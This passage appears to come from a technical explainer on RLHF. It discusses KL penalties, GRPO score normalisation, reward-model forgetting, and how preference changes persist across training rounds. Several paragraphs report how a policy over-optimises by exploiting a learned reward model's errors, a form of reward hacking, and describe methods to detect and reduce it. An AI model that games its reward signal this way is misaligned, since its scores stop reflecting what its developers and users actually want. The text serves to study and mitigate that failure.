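With rewards of 0 and 1, a large share of the model's answers may earn the top reward of 1. A learned reward model gives each response its own score, so responses rarely tie for the highest. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would write only the top-scoring response to each prompt. If the original model wrote that response once in a million answers, the KL divergence from the original model would be 13.8, compared with 0.36 in the example above. The KL penalty made little difference for Chen and colleagues, but it probably matters much more with a learned reward model.

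GRPO also gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all correct, because they all receive the same score. A learned reward model almost always scores some answers higher than others. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 have the same effect as scores of 0, 1 and 2. Training can therefore keep changing the policy based on differences that no person would notice.

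Results with human preferences are more mixed. Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback improved their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on standard ability tests given without worked examples, but severely harmed their smaller models' performance. They also note that OpenAI mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning for InstructGPT to avoid such declines. Neither result includes a comparison with an offline preference loss, so they can't show whether DPO would have done more damage.

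When preferences change, staying close to the old policy can preserve outdated behavior. If people used to like emoji but no longer care either way, an updated reward model scores answers with and without them equally, which provides no signal for on-policy training to change how often the policy uses them. If people now dislike emoji, the reward must be strong enough to overcome the policy's tendency to stay close to its old behavior.

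### When the reward model fails

A reward model is a neural network trained on batches of labels, so it can forget too. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on held-out comparisons from the relationship posts. Its accuracy was 74.4% after the first task and fell to 69.7% after further training on the second. With MAS (memory aware synapses), which restricts changes to important weights, it fell only to 72.0%. The test set had about 45,000 comparisons, so these drops are too large to be due to chance.

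Some of this loss carried over to the policy. In the second round, the policy's score on the first task fell by 0.144 when PPO trained it against the reward model without MAS, and by 0.080 when PPO used the reward model with MAS. Almost half of what looked like forgetting in the policy therefore came from the reward model. A developer can check for this before any reinforcement learning by testing the updated reward model on old comparisons that still hold.

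Tang and colleagues' measurements showed that a reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *RLHF Deciphered* explains that the reward model learned from the initial model's responses, which mostly deserve low scores, so its high scores are poorly calibrated. New human labels on the latest responses correct this and also reveal changes in preference.

If the reward model stays fixed, the policy eventually over-optimizes by exploiting the reward model's errors, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. To find where this begins, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then trained the policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores.

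That check cannot detect an outdated preference. Both halves contain last year's labels, so both reward models would reward emoji and their scores would agree. Comparing a reward model trained on all labels with one trained only on recent labels would be more informative, if the recent batch is large enough to train on.

Repeating the cycle seems to reduce exploitation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds, with a "gold-standard" reward model standing in for people. Over-optimization shrank from round to round as the trained reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the gains levelled off after three rounds. The simulation provides little evidence about changing preferences because the gold standard was a stable target.

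The most robust choice in that simulation was to restart each round's policy from the base model, though this made optimization less flexible. Restarting discards everything the policy learned in earlier rounds, including any errors it picked up from earlier reward models. An old preference therefore survives only if the new reward model still contains it and the training prompts allow the policy to learn it again.
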